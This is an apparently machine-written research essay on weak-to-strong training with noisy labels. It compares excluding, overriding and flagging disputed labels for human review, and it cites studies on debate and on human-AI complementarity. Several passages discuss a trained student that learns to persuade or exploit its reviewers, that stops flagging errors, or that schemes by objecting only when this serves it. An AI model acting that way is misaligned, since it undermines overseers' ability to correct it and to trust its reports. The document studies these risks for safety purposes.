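Some noisy-label methods instead train two networks side by side and update them only on examples where their predictions differ, since the networks learn little from examples on which they agree. The disagreement in these methods is between two learners rather than between a learner and its label, but the reasoning still applies to exclusion, because excluding disputed cases would remove most of the training signal in the running example.

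Liu and Alahi's own method is one of the closest to excluding disputed cases. It replaces the single weak supervisor with a hierarchy of specialists in image recognition. The student first trains on labels from a generalist. Then, for each image, the method uses the label from the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's. It drops labels that conflict too strongly with the prediction of a student trained in the same specialism, and as a further check it compares these specialised students with the general one.

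On OpenAI's image-recognition test, the full method beat training on a single supervisor's labels by more than 15%. The specialists probably contributed much of this, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of dropping disputed cases alone. The method also uses the latest student's predictions as the best available estimate of the correct labels. If the generalist has already taught the student a consistent error, the student may pick specialists that share the error and reject labels from those that don't.

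Other recent work has moved away from keeping only the cleanest labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic supervisors label each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority decides. Some supervisors are language models acting as judges, while others continue the reasoning from that step many times and count how often it reaches the known final answer.

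The method gives each step two scores. The first measures how much the supervisors agree. It is one minus the variance of their labels, with correct as 1 and incorrect as 0, so it is 1 if five supervisors all agree and 0.84 if they split four to one. The second is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps, which indicates whether the supervisors tend to agree on that kind of reasoning.

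Each score can be high or low, which gives four groups of steps. Chan and colleagues choose whole chains of reasoning to make the four groups as equal in size as possible, rather than training only on the group with two high scores. They can then leave the labels of particular groups out of the loss. Their reason for balancing the groups is that training mainly on easy chains, where agreement on most steps is trivial, or on chains that are mostly noise hinders generalisation. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps.

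A developer could adapt this to disputed cases by keeping some disputes from every subject and level of difficulty. That would preserve some of the 60 correcting labels but also keep more wrong ones. It would not remove the shared errors, because steps on which all the supervisors make the same mistake get the highest possible agreement score.

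## Flagging disputed cases to people

Exclusion deletes a disputed label before anyone has looked at it again. Flagging sends the case back to a person, who sees the label beside the student's answer and decides what goes into the training set. For the date-parsing program, the steps are:

1. The developer finds that the student's own view is "correct" and the reviewer's label is "buggy".
2. The student gives its reasons, perhaps by explaining the unfamiliar idiom and tracing an example date through the code.
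3. A person reads the program, the label and the reasons. This can be the original reviewer or someone with more expertise.
4. The person changes the label to "correct", upholds "buggy", or leaves the program out.

The student's disagreement now only prompts a second look at a label, rather than vetoing it. A reviewer who has forbidden an AI to delete log files can therefore uphold the ban even after reading that the files are safe to delete. The developer also gets a record of every dispute and its outcome, which could show that the student keeps wrongly disputing labels about security flaws.

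### How accurate the reviewer must be

If the reviewer decides all 220 disputes in the running example and is right on a share a of them, the number of wrong labels is

40 + 220 × (1 − a)

The 40 are the shared errors, which never reach the reviewer.

| Treatment | Cases kept | Wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak labels unchanged | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Full overriding | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Exclusion | 780 | 40 (5.1%) |
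| Flagging, reviewer right on 60% | 1,000 | 128 (12.8%) |
| Flagging, reviewer right on 80% | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |
| Flagging, reviewer right on 90% | 1,000 | 62 (6.2%) |
| Flagging, reviewer right on 95% | 1,000 | 51 (5.1%) |

Full overriding, which accepts the student's answer in all 220 disputes, is right in 160 of them, or about 73%. Flagging disputes to a reviewer beats this only if the reviewer is right more often. Review is therefore worth paying for only if the reviewer can tell the student's good objections from its bad ones.

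Excluding disputed cases leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than sending them to a reviewer, unless the reviewer's accuracy is about 95% or higher. But a reviewer who is right on 90% of both kinds of dispute keeps 54 of the 60 labels that could correct the student, while exclusion discards all 60.

If the reviewer is the original supervisor, 90% accuracy would be hard to reach. The supervisor's first labels were right in only 60 of the 220 disputes. After reading the student's reasons, the supervisor would have to correct about 144 of the 160 mistaken labels and keep 54 of the 60 correct ones.

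### What review costs and which disputes to send

The time reviewers need varies widely with the task. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) told workers to spend 30 to 60 seconds comparing two responses to an everyday instruction. At that speed, 220 disputes would take two to four hours. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave people about 20 minutes to research each question in law, surgery or an invented language. At that speed, 220 disputes would take about 73 hours.

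A developer can save time by sending only some of the disputes to a reviewer. Suppose the developer overrides the label in the 140 confident disputes from the earlier example, 10 of them wrongly, and sends the other 80 to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. That leaves 40 + 10 + 8 = 58 wrong labels, slightly fewer than full review would leave, and the reviewer checks only about a third as many disputes. If the student's confidence is uninformative, the same plan leaves about 86 wrong labels.

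Two experiments tested whether an AI's confidence is a good guide to which cases people should judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and ran it on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

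*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on a wider range of problems, from exam questions to spotting deception, with more than 420 participants. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the best combination of people and AI was right on 69.3%, but the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it did no better than chance.

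Flagging selects cases where a person and a model have already disagreed, and neither study chose cases that way. Disagreement may well be a better signal than confidence, but a person has to label every case first.

### Whether people judge better with a model's help

The central assumption of flagging is that people can find a capable model's mistakes if they look carefully. Recchia and colleagues came close to testing this. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each. Participants gave a first opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4, researched the question and then gave a final opinion. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research guidelines, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

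The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with guidelines were right on 73%, and those without on 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The guidelines may have been part of the problem, because experts thought only 39% of those written for the wrong answers would lead a non-expert toward the truth.

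Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can look like good oversight. In the running example, a reviewer who knew the answer to 30% of each kind of dispute and accepted the student's answer in the rest would leave 82 wrong labels, compared with 100 from overriding. But the reviewer would catch the student's mistakes only on questions they could already answer, and the benefit would shrink as the tasks got harder.

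Reviewers' accuracy depends on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of presenting an AI fact-checker's work on the sentences it was least sure about. Showing search results with selected quotations worked best. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With the search results and quotations, a majority vote was right on 84.5% of the sentences the AI was least sure about, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

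In a later round, the quotations no longer helped the raters, who were more experienced by then, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

A drawback of flagging is that on a yes/no question, the flag itself reveals the student's answer. A reviewer who marked a program as buggy and gets it back knows that the student labeled it as correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation.

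If reviewers sided with the student in every disputed case, flagging would produce the same labels as full overriding. To make this less likely, the developer could mix in cases on which the two models agree, without telling reviewers which are disputed, and show reviewers the evidence before the student's verdict.

Another option is to have one copy of the model argue for the label and another for the student's answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of debate with 507 people across five conditions. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and roughly half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments on both sides.

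Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%) when participants could question a single model that argued for an assigned answer. Showing people only the student's reasons for disputing a label resembles the single-model setup, so these results are some reason to show them the argument for the label too.

Still, a reviewer who was right on 57.6% of disputes would leave about 133 wrong labels in the running example, more than full overriding would leave. The comparison is a little unfair, because each side in the debates was right half the time, while a reviewer in the running example could learn that the student is usually right. In a pooled sample, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when Carro and colleagues kept only the 27.6% of judgments with the highest confidence. A developer could likewise leave out disputes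 on which the reviewer remains unsure, but this would discard most of them.

Using a weaker model as the reviewer would be cheaper but less dependable. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise their own earlier judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On four trials each, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected. A reviewer who reads "you marked this program as buggy" may therefore defend the label without any real reason for it. Wu's justification page hid the other response, so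 a flag should show both answers, and reviewers should give a new judgment before they see the old one.

Wu also found that wrong labels do more damage on close calls. Reversing the 30% of preference labels with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed a reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. If disputed cases tend to be close calls, a reviewer's mistakes on them will do more damage than the same number of mistakes on clearer cases.

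### Reviewing the student's replacement labels

Iterative label refinement, a method from Ye and colleagues, is the closest thing to a full trial of flagging. The developer splits an unreliable supervisor's written answers in half and trains one copy of the student model on each half. Each copy then answers the questions it wasn't trained on, so it can't just repeat a label it has learned. The supervisor compares each new answer with the old one and picks the better. The developer replaces at most 15% of the answers in a round, trains a new student from scratch on the result, and repeats the process.

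With small models as supervisors, the method beat a common form of preference training in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database code and safe responses to instructions. The supervisor's choices mattered even though they were unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of answers without the supervisor's review, performance got worse over the rounds, which is direct evidence that review works better than unreviewed replacement.

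Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. That holds when the old and new answers are equally likely to be better. In the running example, the student is right in most of the 220 disputes, so even choosing by coin toss would cut the number of wrong labels from 200 to 150. If the student were right in only 60 disputes, choosing by coin toss would raise the number of wrong labels from 100 to 150.

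They also ran a study in which people had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a reviewer replaced this with the model's correct explanation. The method again did better than preference training. But these people made mistakes because they were short of time, and they could compare the answers fairly easily. Reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge a dispute would probably do worse.

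### Combining better supervision with better training

Flagging improves some labels but leaves others wrong, so a developer may still want a training method that tolerates errors. Ansh proposes treating flagging and error-tolerant training as one research problem. In the scheme with critiques and confidence ratings, the developer can train on all the comparisons with a confidence loss instead of keeping only the confident ones. In a second scheme, a person splits a task into parts for a weaker model, and a stronger model learns from the combined results as labels. Adding noise to these labels might discourage the stronger model from simulating the person and the weaker model together.

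Leike, who worked on OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments, lists several other combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People could label preferences with an AI's help, and a weak-to-strong method could then train the strongest available model on those labels. People could also judge debates, and a model could extend their judgments to new debates. Or a developer could train with one approach and use the other as a check. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) applied the debate version to science questions. A weak model read both sides' final arguments before labelling each answer for the student.

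Leike's main reservation is that training on tasks nobody can evaluate takes a "leap of faith", and that a superhuman model would probably know when its developers were taking it. Ansh is also unsure how anyone could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong methods if the model were scheming (deliberately working to defeat its developers' checks). Flagging has the same weakness, because a scheming student could choose to object only when that suited it.

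Reviewers can also return an objection instead of choosing a label. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. On competition mathematics, the strong model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, although its critic could solve only 40% of the problems. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt, because the comparison was with a model that answered only once. Misleading comments sometimes cancelled the benefit. To train on the comments, Jin and colleagues kept only those that led to a correct revision, which requires an answer key.

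### What rewarding flags would teach

Everything so far assumes that the developer finds the disputes by measuring the student's view. A developer might instead train the student to raise flags itself. Suppose it earns 1 point when a reviewer accepts a flag and loses c points when the reviewer rejects it. If p is the chance of acceptance, raising a flag pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty, flagging always raises the student's expected reward, so the reviewer gets far too many cases. With a penalty of c = 1, flagging raises it only if the reviewer is more likely than not to accept. The formula does not include whether the student is right.

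This can teach the student not to flag wrong labels. If the reviewer distrusts the unfamiliar idiom and accepts only 20% of objections about it, a student whose objections are always right still loses 0.6 points per flag on average. The student then learns to stop objecting, and the labels that most need review stay unchanged.

It can also teach persuasion. Suppose the reviewer accepts 6 of the student's 60 mistaken objections, and more convincing explanations raise that to 30. The student gains 48 points with c = 1, and the number of wrong labels rises from 62 to 86. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained on debates before a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment they cite, models trained on debate exploited the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback, so the outcome probably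 depends on the details.

It is safer not to reward the student when its flags succeed. The developer would measure disagreement with a probe or a prompt, and train on the final label but not on the student's explanation. Some pressure to convince reviewers would remain, because answers that convince them become training targets for the next student. Rewarding flags based on a later check against reliable answers would reduce this pressure further, but the developer would need those answers.

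### Mistakes that survive review

The errors that survive review are likely to be the more harmful ones, because they tend to follow a pattern that the student can easily learn. Suppose 100 of the supervisor's 160 disputed errors are careless slips and 60 come from distrust of a particular idiom. A second look might correct 95 of the slips but only 15 of the others. Of the 50 remaining errors, 45 would then come from that distrust.

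Flagging is less likely than full overriding to teach a student to discount oversight, because a reviewer keeps the supervisor's verdict more often. Having a person make the final decision is not enough by itself, since a student trained only on the final labels cannot tell whether a reviewer or a formula changed them. Suppose every prompt includes the supervisor's first verdict. Full overriding replaces that verdict in all 220 disputes. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time keeps it in 70 of them, 54 correctly and 16 by mistake. The student then has some reason to take the verdict seriously, unless the reviewer gives in to nearly every objection.

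Reviewing the disputed cases leaves the 40 errors that the supervisor and student share, and if reviewers are 90% accurate, these make up almost two-thirds of the remaining wrong labels. The developer can look for shared errors by also sending reviewers a random sample of the agreed cases, which would help hide which cases are disputed. A sample of 100 would contain about five shared errors and increase the review work by almost half, from 220 cases to 320. A reviewer with the same misconception as the supervisor and student would miss all five.
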